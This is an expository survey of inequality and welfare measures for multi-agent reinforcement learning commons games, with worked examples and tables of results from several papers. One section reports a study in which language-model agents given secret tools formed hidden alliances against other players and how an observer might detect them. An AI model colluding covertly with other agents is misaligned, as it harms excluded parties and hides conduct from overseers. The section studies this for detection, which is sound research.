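Some economists think the principle is too demanding. Chen and Hooker report Chateauneuf and Moyes's objection that a transfer between two people can widen the gap between them and others. If the agent with 25 apples gives 5 to the agent with 15, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.16, but the poorest agent, with 10, is now 10 apples behind the next instead of 5. The principle also doesn't account for how the apples change hands. If the slowest harvester stole 5 apples from the quickest, the scores would improve just as much as if the quickest had given them freely.

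The other property is scale invariance, which means multiplying all returns by the same positive number leaves the index unchanged. Jain and colleagues rejected the variance as an index because it lacks this property. If three users get 1, 3 and 5 dollars, the variance is 4, but in cents it is 40,000. Scale invariance is useful for learning agents too, since a designer can score an apple as 1 point or as 10. But every return in the collapse is 0.4 times the return under restraint, so a scale-invariant index has the same value in both cases.

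In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues trained pairs of agents on Harvest. Selfish agents had the most equal returns, with an equality score of 0.99, but they left hardly any apples on the map. Agents trained to care about each other's returns scored 0.96 and gathered almost 50% more.

To allow for justified differences, Jain and colleagues divided each user's share by the share that the user had a right to, and applied the index to the results. If one of two customers pays twice as much as the other, the index reaches 1 when that customer gets two-thirds of the resource. An observer who knew how quick each harvester was could adjust for speed in the same way, and returns that differed only because of skill would then score 1. The observer would have to measure speed separately, because anyone who inferred it from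 the returns would conclude that the excluder was four times as quick as its neighbours.

### Secret alliances

An inequality index works best when one part of a group gains at the expense of another. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested this with four language-model agents that played a text version of Clean Up and a bluffing card game called Liar's Bar. Partway through a series of games, they offered one agent a secret tool, either a private message channel or strategic hints, to share with a partner of its choice. The other two players did not know about the alliance. The table gives the equality of the players' accumulated scores at the end:

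| Game | No secret tool | Secret hints | Secret channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0.937 | 0.786 | 0.670 |
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.694 | 0.595 |

Equality fell in every case, and the gap between alliance members and the others widened. In Clean Up, the outsiders almost stopped cleaning and zapping, and their scores levelled off. In Liar's Bar, partners with a private channel showed each other their cards and promised not to challenge each other's bluffs. Zeng and Rudzicz ran each condition with three random seeds, so the exact figures are uncertain.

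An observer can detect the alliances from the index only by comparing it with the score for honest play in the same game. Honest play in Liar's Bar scored 0.741, lower than the score for Clean Up with secret hints. A single threshold of 0.75 for both games would therefore flag the honest Liar's Bar players and miss the alliance in Clean Up.

### Agents that dislike inequality

Before language-model agents, researchers had already used inequality as a signal for the agents themselves. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people turn down unequal offers and punish free riders. Each agent's reward $r_i$ is reduced both when others are ahead and when it is ahead itself:

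$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much an agent dislikes being behind, and $\beta$ sets how much it dislikes being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the first to envy and the second to guilt. They got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. With those weights, the excluder in the four harvests would value its 60 apples at 57.75, since it is 45 ahead of everyone else and loses 5 per cent of that. Each excluded agent would value its 15 apples at −41.25.

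Agents rarely collect apples at the same moment in a game that lasts a thousand steps, so comparing their rewards step by step would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running score that shrank by a fixed proportion at every step before the new reward was added. All agents could see one another's running scores.

They trained groups of five on Clean Up and Harvest. In both games, an agent could fine another with a beam that cost the shooter 1 point and the target 50. The two kinds of aversion worked in different games:

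| Game | Dislike of being ahead | Dislike of being behind |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Strong benefit; two of the five agents did most of the cleaning | No benefit |
| Harvest | Small benefit, with all five averse | Large benefit, even with one averse agent out of five |

In Clean Up, an agent that dislikes being ahead soon learns that cleaning reduces its lead, because cleaning produces apples for the others to eat. Fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents have to limit their harvesting, and whether an agent is ahead depends on a layout of apples that changes quickly, so guilt about being ahead is a noisy signal. An agent that dislikes being behind fines others as they overharvest.

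Overharvesting rewards an agent immediately but does its damage later, so the agent has trouble learning that it was a mistake. The resulting inequality also appears immediately, which is why Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system". The benefit of inequity aversion disappeared when they delayed the inequality signal.

This is good evidence that inequality can point to overharvesting while there is still time to stop it, at least among agents of similar ability. Where skill differs, an agent that is behind has the same motive to fine a neighbour that is merely quick as one that overharvests. Each fine also took 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples, and the Harvest groups lost a large part of what they gathered to fines. Clean Up had no such losses, but the method worked there only when nearly every agent disliked being ahead, because selfish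 agents could easily exploit the others.

### Who does the work

Equal returns can also hide unequal effort. Suppose two agents play Clean Up and eat 50 apples each, but one of them also does all the cleaning. Their equality score is 1, although one is living off the other's work. Wei and colleagues therefore apply the same formula to labour. If $L^i$ is the number of steps that agent $i$ spends cleaning, the evenness of labour is

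$$M = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j}|L^i - L^j|}{(N-1)\sum_{i}L^i}$$

$M$ is 1 when all agents clean equally and 0 when one agent does all the cleaning. The formula for the equality of rewards also uses $N-1$, so the two scores share a scale.

In ten training runs, pairs of agents played a hard version of Clean Up in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. An agent that cleaned at least 50 times per episode counted as a cleaner, and any other as a free rider.

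| Agents | Reward per step | Equality of rewards | Evenness of labour | Runs with two cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity-averse (Hughes and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

The inequity-averse pairs shared rewards more equally than labour, so measuring rewards alone hides some of the inequality. Their reward score of 0.60 corresponds to a 70 to 30 split of the apples, and their labour score of 0.22 to an 89 to 11 split of the work. In seven of the ten runs, one agent was a free rider. According to Wei and colleagues, inequity aversion mostly led the free rider to leave some apples for the cleaner, and did little to make the free rider help with the cleaning.

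However, uneven labour is not always free riding. In the best results Hughes and colleagues got in Clean Up, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. If those two shared all of it equally, $M$ would be just 0.25. One agent may be better placed to clean, or the others may compensate it for its work. An observer needs to know the group's norm about who should clean before calling anyone a free rider.

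The observer also has to decide which actions count as work. That is easy in Clean Up, where cleaning is a separate action. In Harvest, agents contribute by leaving apples on the tree, so there is no action to count. The labour score measures conduct, even though its formula comes from the study of incomes.

### Levelling down

The best-known objection to valuing equality is that a group can become more equal by making its richest members poorer. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* If somebody destroyed 45 of the excluder's 60 apples, all five agents would have 15 each. The Gini coefficient would fall from 0.30 to 0, but nobody would be better off.

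Learning agents level down if their rewards favour it. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that removed whatever the richer one had not yet collected. Selfish agents never pressed it, but agents whose rewards penalised being behind did, although they gained no apples. In a more extreme case, some of Mohamed and colleagues' Clean Up groups stopped eating altogether.

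Moderate egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down makes things better in one respect but worse overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this reply because he thinks a moral theory must also be judged on what it says makes outcomes better or worse, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. One way is to deny that an outcome must be better for somebody to be better in any respect.

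For someone choosing a measure, the moderate reply is enough, provided that the measure includes the other values. An index used alone does not. Chen and Hooker describe a combination by Eisenhandler and Tzur that multiplies the total by $1 - G$, as Jaques and colleagues did. The product simplifies to

$$U(1 - G) = \sum_{i} R^i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}|R^i - R^j|$$

In a group of five, an extra apple raises this score by 0.2 if it goes to the richest agent and by 1.8 if it goes to the poorest. Because even the richest agent's apples add to the score, destroying apples to make the group more equal never improves it. For example, the exclusion harvest scores 84, and destroying 45 of the richest agent's apples would lower that to 75.

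Chen and Hooker ask why the total and the gaps should have exactly these weights, and they find other weights just as hard to justify. The combined measure also fails to distinguish innocent inequality from inequality caused by a norm violation. It reasonably gives restraint 100 and the collapse 40, but it gives unequal skill 80, which is lower than the score for exclusion.

### Negative returns

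The Gini coefficient assumes that no agent's return is negative. If one agent's return is 10 and another's is −8, the gap is 18 and the total is 2, so the coefficient is 18 ÷ (2 × 2) = 4.5, although the maximum for two agents should be 0.5. With returns of 10 and −10, the coefficient is undefined because the total is zero. With returns of 8 and −10, it is −4.5, which is below the value of 0 that represents perfect equality.

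Games with fines often produce negative returns. An agent that eats 10 apples and receives one 50-point fine ends up with −40. In the Clean Up experiments of Wei and colleagues, every method started with negative returns because untrained agents fired the fining beam at random. Jain and colleagues required shares to be non-negative for their index to be used.

The usual remedy is to convert outcomes before computing the index. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018), which uses inequality indices to judge algorithms' decisions, requires a "benefit function" that turns each person's outcome into a non-negative number. The result depends heavily on the function chosen. Adding 8 to returns of 10 and −8 gives 18 and 0, with a Gini coefficient of 0.5, the maximum for two agents. Adding 100 gives 110 and 92, with a coefficient of about 0.04. An observer could instead count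 only apples eaten, but that would leave out the fines, which may be the main harm that agents do to one another.

Measures that don't divide by the total are safer. The right-hand side of the formula above still works with negative returns. It gives −7 for returns of 10 and −8, and 2 for two agents with 1 each. The rewards of Hughes and colleagues also use plain differences, so they still work when agents are fined.

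### Who falls short

Swapping two agents' returns changes neither the Gini coefficient nor the Jain index. Suppose the exclusion harvest happens in five episodes. If each agent is the excluder once, they all finish with 120 apples. If the same agent is the excluder every time, it finishes with 300 and the others with 75 each. The Gini coefficient is 0.30 in every episode in both cases, so the difference shows up only in the accumulated returns.

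The same problem arises within an episode. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained agents to fish from a shared stock while watching a meaningless number that changed in a regular cycle. In one group of four, two agents learned to fish on the first and third numbers and the other two on the second and fourth. If the active pair caught equal amounts, the Gini coefficient for any single step would be 0.5, even though taking turns is fair. Danassis and colleagues report both the Gini coefficient and the Jain index, but neither can distinguish agents waiting for a turn from agents that never get one.

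Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, propose a measure that keeps track of individuals. They choose a tolerance $\tau$ and treat returns within that proportion of the group's mean $\bar{R}$ as equal enough. An agent's excess is the distance by which it falls outside this band, above or below:

$$e_i = \max\left(|R^i - \bar{R}| - \tau\bar{R},\ 0\right)$$

The list of excesses identifies the agents outside the band and how far out they are. Nguyen and colleagues then compute a single figure, the Minimum Reallocation of Excess, where $\bar{e}$ is the average excess:

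$$H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|e_i - \bar{e}|$$

The band can remove the false alarm over unequal skill. With a tolerance of 0.5, the band in that harvest runs from 10 to 30 apples, which includes all five agents, so $H$ is 0. Under exclusion the band runs from 12 to 36, only the excluder is outside it, and $H$ is 19.2. But this works because the tolerance happens to match the spread of skill. With a tolerance of 0.2, four of the five agents in the unequal-skill harvest fall outside the band, and $H$ is 6.4.

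The single figure has a more serious flaw. It measures how unevenly the excess is spread but, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, does not distinguish agents above the mean from those below it. If four agents have 10, 10, 30 and 30, each is 10 away from the mean of 20. Their excesses are equal, so $H$ is 0, although two agents have three times as much as the others. In a group of two, $H$ is always 0. Nguyen and colleagues state that the measure satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, but their formula does not. If an agent with 30 gives 5 to an agent with 10, the returns become 15, 10, 25 and 30, and with a tolerance of 0.2, $H$ rises from 0 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues suggest splitting the measure into parts above and below the mean, which would reveal such cases.

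They also used the measure in training, by adding a penalty that grows while $H$ stays above a set limit. One test was a game in which agents that collect more become larger and faster. In another, four agents share a single server. The table gives averages over 100 runs of the server game for three existing training methods, each with and without the penalty:

| Method | Server use | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent | CV | $H$ |
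|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 98% | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 17.6 |
| COMA with penalty | 95% | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 10.5 |
| FEN | 93% | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.04 | 10.9 |
| FEN with penalty | 94% | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 7.4 |
| WQMIX | 35% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| WQMIX with penalty | 78% | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 9.1 |

Nguyen and colleagues report a reduction in $H$ of about 20 to 60 per cent across both games, with little or no loss of output. In the server game, the worst-off agent still got very little, and with COMA and the penalty, the best-off agent got about twenty times as much. WQMIX without the penalty has the lowest $H$ in the table because its agents left the server idle most of the time, so there was little to share unequally.

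Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven methods on the server game, and the coefficient of variation ranks them in exactly the same order as $H$. This experiment therefore also does not show that $H$ detects anything the older indices miss. The list of individual excesses is the more useful part of their proposal, because it shows an observer which agents to look at.

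## The case for giving weight to the worst-off

An inequality index improves under levelling down and gives the collapse a perfect score. An observer can avoid both results and still favour the poor if it judges outcomes by welfare, as utilitarians do, but counts an apple for more when it goes to an agent that has less. Parfit called the moral idea behind this the priority view. Destroying apples can never improve such a score, because it helps nobody. The measures in this family differ in how much extra weight they give to the worst-off, and the most extreme one counts only the worst-off.

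### Maximin and leximin

Maximin ranks outcomes by the return of the worst-off agent, $\min_i R^i$. Its best-known defender is Rawls, who set out an early version of his theory in *Justice as Fairness* (1958) and the full one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from an "original position", in which nobody knows their own place in it. He argued that because this starting point is fair, whatever they agree on is fair too. He thought that people who could not estimate their chances, and who would have to live with the result, would want the worst place to be as good as possible. They would accept an inequality only if it benefited those at the bottom.

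As Chiong notes in *The Social Safety Net*, these are principles for organising a society. Rawls applied them to major institutions, such as an economic system, and to people's prospects over a whole life. Harsanyi objected that a strict follower of maximin in New York would have to turn down a far better job in Chicago because the plane might crash. The reply was also that Rawls had not offered maximin as a rule for everyday decisions.

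The norm is the nearest thing to an institution in the commons game. A Rawlsian could use maximin to choose between possible norms and then judge each agent by whether it follows the chosen one, rather than treat a low minimum return as proof of a violation. Rawls also ranked equal basic liberties above the distribution of shares, so a norm that let one agent drive the others off might be rejected without comparing returns.

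Under maximin, only the return of the worst-off matters. If three of the four excluded agents in the exclusion harvest each found five more apples, the minimum would stay at 15. The lexicographic version, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off agents, then the third, and so on, so it would count the extra apples as an improvement. But it still gives the worst-off absolute priority, and ranks five returns of 16 above one return of 15 and four of 1,000.

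### Agents that track the worst-off

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built maximin into learning agents called RAWL·E. Four agents forage for berries on a grid. They lose health at every step, regain some by eating, and die if their health runs out. They can also throw berries to one another. An agent's well-being is how long it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries.

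After acting, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group, $v_{\min}$, with its value before the action, and adds a sanction $F$ to its own reward:

$$F = \begin{cases} +0.4 & \text{if } v_{\min} \text{ rose} \\ 0 & \text{if } v_{\min} \text{ stayed the same} \\ -0.4 & \text{if } v_{\min} \text{ fell} \end{cases}$$

Woodgate and colleagues describe the penalty slightly differently in their account of the experiments, saying that an agent loses 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but chose another action.

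They used two scenarios. In the capabilities harvest, tall agents can see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the allotment harvest, each agent can pick only from its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. The baseline agents used the same learning algorithm without the sanction. They too earned 0.5 for throwing a berry, so they already had a reason to share. To stop the sanction from simply giving RAWL·E agents more reward, Woodgate and colleagues cut their rewards for finding and eating berries from 1 to 0.8. The table gives averages over 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps:

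| Measure | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E | Allotment: baseline | Allotment: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gini coefficient of berries eaten | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
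| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Robustness (steps survived) | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

In the allotment harvest, the worst-off agent's well-being rose by about half, and inequality halved. The differences in the fewest berries eaten by any agent and in the total eaten were not statistically significant, and the gain in survival was real but very small. So the clearest gains are in well-being, the quantity the sanction rewards. A thrown berry raises the receiver's well-being as soon as it arrives, even if the receiver never eats it.

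Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm once 90 per cent of the agents share it, so in a group of four, all must share it. In one norm that emerged, agents throw a berry when they are healthy, have some berries and see a neighbour doing badly. In the allotment harvest, RAWL·E groups used such cooperative norms about 42 times on average, compared with about 26 times for baseline groups.

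The experiment had no group that trained on total well-being, so it can't show whether maximin did better than a sum would have. It also gives little support for using the minimum as a signal of norm violations, because everyone loses health at every step and the minimum tends to fall even when nobody misbehaves.

### From the sum to the minimum

Some formulas fall between these extremes, giving the worst-off more weight without ignoring everyone else. In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021) require a fair welfare function to treat all agents alike, to increase when a richer agent gives to a poorer one (which the sum does not), and to increase when someone gains and nobody loses (which maximin does not always do).

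Nash welfare passes all three when returns are positive. It is the product of the agents' returns:

$$W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} R^i$$

The $N$th root of the product, the geometric mean, ranks outcomes the same way and has the advantage of being measured in apples, the same unit as the returns. Doubling one agent's return offsets halving another's, however rich either is. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which network engineers call proportional fairness. When people divide up goods, a high product also helps to limit envy.

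The generalized Gini function sorts the returns from poorest to richest, $R^{(1)} \le R^{(2)} \le \dots \le R^{(N)}$, and gives each a smaller weight than the one before:

$$W_{\text{GG}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k R^{(k)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_N > 0$$

The total multiplied by $1 - G$, which Jaques and colleagues used, belongs to this family. Its weights fall in equal steps from the poorest agent to the richest.

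Alpha-fairness has a single parameter, $\alpha$, which sets how strongly the measure favours the poor:

$$W_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(R^i)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ne 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log R^i$$

A small gain for an agent with return $R$ has weight proportional to $R^{-\alpha}$. A gain for an agent with 15 apples has the same weight as an equal gain for an agent with 60 when $\alpha$ is 0, four times the weight when $\alpha$ is 1, and sixteen times when $\alpha$ is 2. This weight depends only on the agent's own return, as the priority view requires, whereas in the generalized Gini function it depends on the agent's rank in the group.

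Both families include the sum and maximin as limiting cases, as Zimmer and colleagues explain:

| Resulting measure | Generalized Gini weights | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | All equal | 0 |
| Nash welfare | None | 1 |
| Maximin | All weight on the poorest | Approaches infinity |
| Leximin | Each weight vastly larger than the next | Approaches infinity |

For the four harvests, the next table uses generalized Gini weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, from poorest to richest, each divided by 15:

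| Harvest | Total | Minimum | Geometric mean | Generalized Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Collapse | 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exclusion | 120 | 15 | 19.8 | 18 |
| Unequal skill | 100 | 10 | 18.6 | 16.7 |

The three new measures all rank restraint first and the collapse last, which neither the total nor the Gini coefficient does. An observer who knew that restraint gives each agent 20 apples would notice both kinds of violation from the minimum, which falls to 8 in the collapse and to 15 under exclusion.

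But all three measures also rank the group with exclusion above the group with unequal skill, because the slowest harvester has fewer apples than any of the excluded agents. An alarm triggered by a minimum below 12 would detect the collapse but miss the exclusion, and it would also go off for the unequal-skill group, where nobody did anything wrong.

Nash welfare is only slightly higher under restraint than under exclusion. Under exclusion, the excluder's return is three times as large and the other four agents each get a quarter less, so the product of returns changes by a factor of 3 × 0.75⁴, or about 0.95. If the excluder gathered 64 apples instead of 60, exclusion would have the higher Nash welfare.

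The geometric mean can be higher under occasional exclusion than under constant restraint. Suppose the same agent drives the others off in two episodes out of five. It averages 36 apples per episode and the others average 18. The geometric mean of these averages is 20.7, compared with 20 under constant restraint. The minimum is 18 and the generalized Gini score is 19.2, so both are still higher under restraint.

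### Four axioms

One way to choose between formulas is to state what any acceptable measure must satisfy and see which ones remain. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a learner whose policy affects several agents, each with its own non-negative rewards. They apply the measure to the agents' expected returns and propose four axioms:

1. Pareto optimality: if one policy gives every agent at least as much as another, and some agent more, it scores higher.
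2. Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each agent's returns under the two.
3. Anonymity: swapping the agents' names changes nothing.
4. Continuity: if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

Mandal and Gan prove that if every state has at least four available actions, only Nash welfare, or a formula that always gives the same ranking, satisfies all four requirements. They adapt a 1979 proof by the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura.

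An example with two agents shows why the product appears. Anonymity makes returns of 2 and 1 as good as returns of 1 and 2. Going from the second pair to the first doubles one agent's return and halves the other's. The second axiom then implies that any other change that doubles one return and halves the other also leaves the score unchanged. Returns of 60 and 15 are therefore as good as 30 and 30, and both pairs have a product of 900.

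Maximin and the generalized Gini function both break the second axiom. In Mandal and Gan's counterexample, action $a$ gives the first agent 1 and the second 0.25, while action $b$ gives them 0 and 0.75. One policy plays each action half the time, and the other plays $a$ three times out of four. The table shows their average rewards per step before and after somebody multiplies the second agent's rewards by four:

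| Policy | Original rewards | Second agent's rewards × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half $a$, half $b$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 2 |
| Three-quarters $a$ | 0.75 and 0.375 | 0.75 and 1.5 |

With the original rewards, maximin ranks the even policy first. After the change, it ranks the other policy first, although each agent's ratio between the two policies is the same as before. The sum ranks the other policy first with the original rewards and the even policy first after the change. The product is higher for the other policy both times.

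A defender of maximin or of weighted sums would reject this axiom. If an apple is worth the same to every agent, the sizes of the returns matter as well as their ratios. In that case, doubling one agent's return from 30 apples to 60 need not make up for halving another's from 30 to 15. The axiom is more attractive when different designers chose their agents' reward scales, because multiplying one agent's rewards by four may change only the units.

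Maximin also breaks the first axiom, because it ignores gains to anyone but the worst-off. Leximin satisfies that axiom but breaks continuity. For two agents, it ranks returns of (1, 5) above (1, 1) and below (2, 2), yet no mixture of (1, 1) and (2, 2) is exactly as good as (1, 5).

Mandal and Gan also prove a guarantee for the worst-off. The policy that maximises Nash welfare gives each of $n$ agents at least $1/n$ of what that agent would get under the maximin policy. For five agents the guarantee is only a fifth, and the bound can't be improved.

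The axioms have had some influence on practice. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites them to justify using Nash welfare in a system that learns from many users' preferences, and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) also uses Nash welfare to evaluate its learners.

### The price of inequality

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson turned welfare functions of this kind into an inequality index. The first step is to find the equal return, $R_{\text{eq}}$, that would be exactly as good as the actual returns if every agent received it. The Atkinson index compares it with the mean return $\bar{R}$:

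$$A = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{eq}}}{\bar{R}}$$

The index is the share of the total that the group could give up without losing welfare if it divided the rest equally. When welfare is measured by Nash welfare, $R_{\text{eq}}$ is the geometric mean of the returns. Under exclusion, five equal returns of 19.8 would give the same welfare as the actual returns. They add up to 99 apples, so the group could give up 21 of its 120, and the index is 0.175. For unequal skill, it is 0.07.

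Under maximin, $R_{\text{eq}}$ is the minimum, so the index is 0.375 for exclusion and 0.5 for unequal skill, which reverses the order. An observer must decide how much weight the poorest should get before saying which of the two harvests is more unequal. Like the Gini coefficient, the index is 0 in the collapse.

### Training on the product

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), Xu, Braud and colleagues trained seven agents on Clean Up to maximise either the sum of their returns or the sum of the logarithms of those returns. The groups trained on logarithms gathered about 120 apples per episode, shared fairly evenly. With the plain sum, the harvest levelled off near 40 apples, only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

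Surprisingly, the first group also had the higher total, so an observer using either measure would rank it first. The result therefore concerns how well agents learn from each measure, and leaves open which one should be used to rank outcomes. Xu, Braud and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on the sum struggles to learn which of its actions helped, because it gets credit for apples that others eat regardless of what it did. The logarithm reduces this problem by dividing each agent's contribution to the learning signal by that agent's expected return.

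Nash welfare, the product of the agents' utilities, can also be hard to learn from. Mandal and Gan measured how far a learner falls short of the best policy over many episodes. The shortfall can grow exponentially with the number of agents under Nash welfare, partly because the product itself does. Their bounds for maximin and the generalized Gini function do not depend on the number of agents. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) reports earlier findings that Nash welfare can slow convergence.

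For some groups, the choice of weights makes no difference. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) studies identical processes, such as machines awaiting replacement, that affect one another only by drawing on a shared budget. A policy that maximises the sum of their expected returns and treats them all alike also maximises every generalized Gini function, because each process has the same expected return. The commons game does not meet these conditions, because each agent's harvest changes how fast the others' apples regrow.

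### One unlucky agent

Under maximin, one agent's bad luck can determine the whole group's score. Suppose all five agents show restraint, but one gets stuck in a corner and gathers only 2 apples. The minimum is then 2, lower than the collapse's 8, although the group has 82 apples instead of 40. The geometric mean is 12.6 and the generalized Gini score is 14, both well above the collapse's 8. A very low minimum is a good reason to look at that agent, which may be stuck because others shut it out.

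Observers can reduce the effect of luck by adding up each agent's returns over several episodes before taking the minimum. For example, when five agents take turns as the excluder, one in each episode, the five episode minima add up to only 75 apples, although each agent finishes with 120.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply maximin to accumulated returns in this way. They train a mediator, a separate agent that decides who moves first in each round. In one example, two players choose between a film and a ballet, and the one who moves first gets 2 while the other gets 1, so the minimum in any round is 1 whoever leads. Over ten rounds, a player who always follows gets 10, but players who alternate get 15 each. The mediator also tracks the agents' past rewards, so it can give fair leaders another turn.

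Bad luck in learning causes a related problem. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Clean Up and a version of the commons game with $\alpha$ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Higher values mostly led to more equal returns. But training became unstable above 1 because the agents that were learning worst dominated the objective. If one of them failed to explore, the whole group's learning suffered. In Clean Up, one of the two algorithms had sharp drops in the number of apples gathered when $\alpha$ was 1.5.

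### Zero and negative returns

Nash welfare is unreliable when returns are zero or negative. If one agent gets nothing, the product of the returns is 0 however well the others do. Two negative returns multiply to a positive number, so two agents that each lose 40 points in fines score 1,600, more than the 400 scored by two agents with 20 apples each. The logarithmic form also fails, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Maximin and the generalized Gini function still work in these cases because they don't multiply returns together or take logarithms.

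Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues add a constant to every return to keep it positive, but this reduces the extra weight given to the poor. Adding 2 apples to each return in the four harvests is enough to rank exclusion above restraint.

Nash welfare comes from bargaining theory, where each party's return is measured from what it would get without an agreement. If agents without a norm would end up in the collapse, that baseline is 8 apples each. Subtracting it gives restraint a score of 12⁵, or 248,832, and exclusion a score of 52 × 7⁴, or 124,852. Restraint's score is now about twice exclusion's instead of slightly higher, but the observer has to know what would have happened without the norm.

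## The case for measuring envy and gaps between groups

A list of returns shows what each agent got from its own share, but not what it would have got from another's. Suppose one forager prefers red berries and another prefers blue, and each gets the colour the other likes. A swap would help both, but their returns alone don't show this. Some researchers therefore assess fairness by comparing agents' claims. They ask whether any agent would prefer another's share, or whether one kind of agent gets less than another without good reason.

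### The swap test

The economist Duncan Foley proposed the best-known test in 1967. "Ask each person to imagine changing places with every other," runs the wording that Velez (2016) quotes in *Fairness and externalities*, and if nobody is willing to change, the division is equitable. In 1974 Hal Varian simplified the test for agents that care only about their own shares, so that each agent just compares its share with the others. If $A_i$ is agent $i$'s share and $v_i$ gives that agent's own value for any share, its envy towards agent $j$ is

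$$e_{ij} = \max\left(v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i),\ 0\right)$$

A division is envy-free if envy is 0 for every pair of agents. "Envy" is a technical term here, as Thomson (2007) explains in *Fair Allocation Rules*, and implies no ill feeling towards the other agent.

Both values in the formula are on the same agent's scale. Multiplying an agent's rewards by four changes the size of its envy but not whether it has any, so an observer can test for envy without deciding how many points for one agent equal a point for another. Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents compared their own rewards with other agents' rewards, so changing the units would have altered their behaviour.

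A related standard is the proportional share. Each of $n$ agents should get at least $1/n$ of what it thinks the whole collection of goods, $M$, is worth:

$$v_i(A_i) \ge \frac{v_i(M)}{n}$$

Economists call an agent's values additive when its value for a share is the sum of its values for the items in it. With additive values, every envy-free division gives each agent at least its proportional share, because an agent that values its own share at least as much as every other share also values it at least as much as the average share.

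### Unequal without envy, equal with it

Suppose one agent holds four red berries and another holds nine blue ones, and each berry is worth 1 to its holder. The agent with the red berries gets only a third of a point from a blue one. The table shows this case and another in which both agents hold the wrong share:

| Case | Agent | Value of own share | Value of the other's share |
|---|---|---|---|
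| Different tastes | Holder of red | 4 | 3 |
| Different tastes | Holder of blue | 9 | 4 |
| Wrong shares | Either agent | 5 | 7 |

When the two agents have different tastes, the Gini coefficient is 0.19, yet neither agent would swap with the other. An egalitarian can still object that one agent's return is less than half of the other's. The envy test does not address that objection because it never compares one agent's points with another's.

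With the wrong shares, the returns are 5 and 5, so the Gini coefficient is 0. Swapping shares would give each agent 7 and raise the total from 10 to 14, so the current division is wasteful. Each agent also gets less than its proportional share of 6, which is half of 12. No formula that uses only the returns can detect this waste, because 5 and 5 have the same sum, minimum and product whether or not a swap would improve them.

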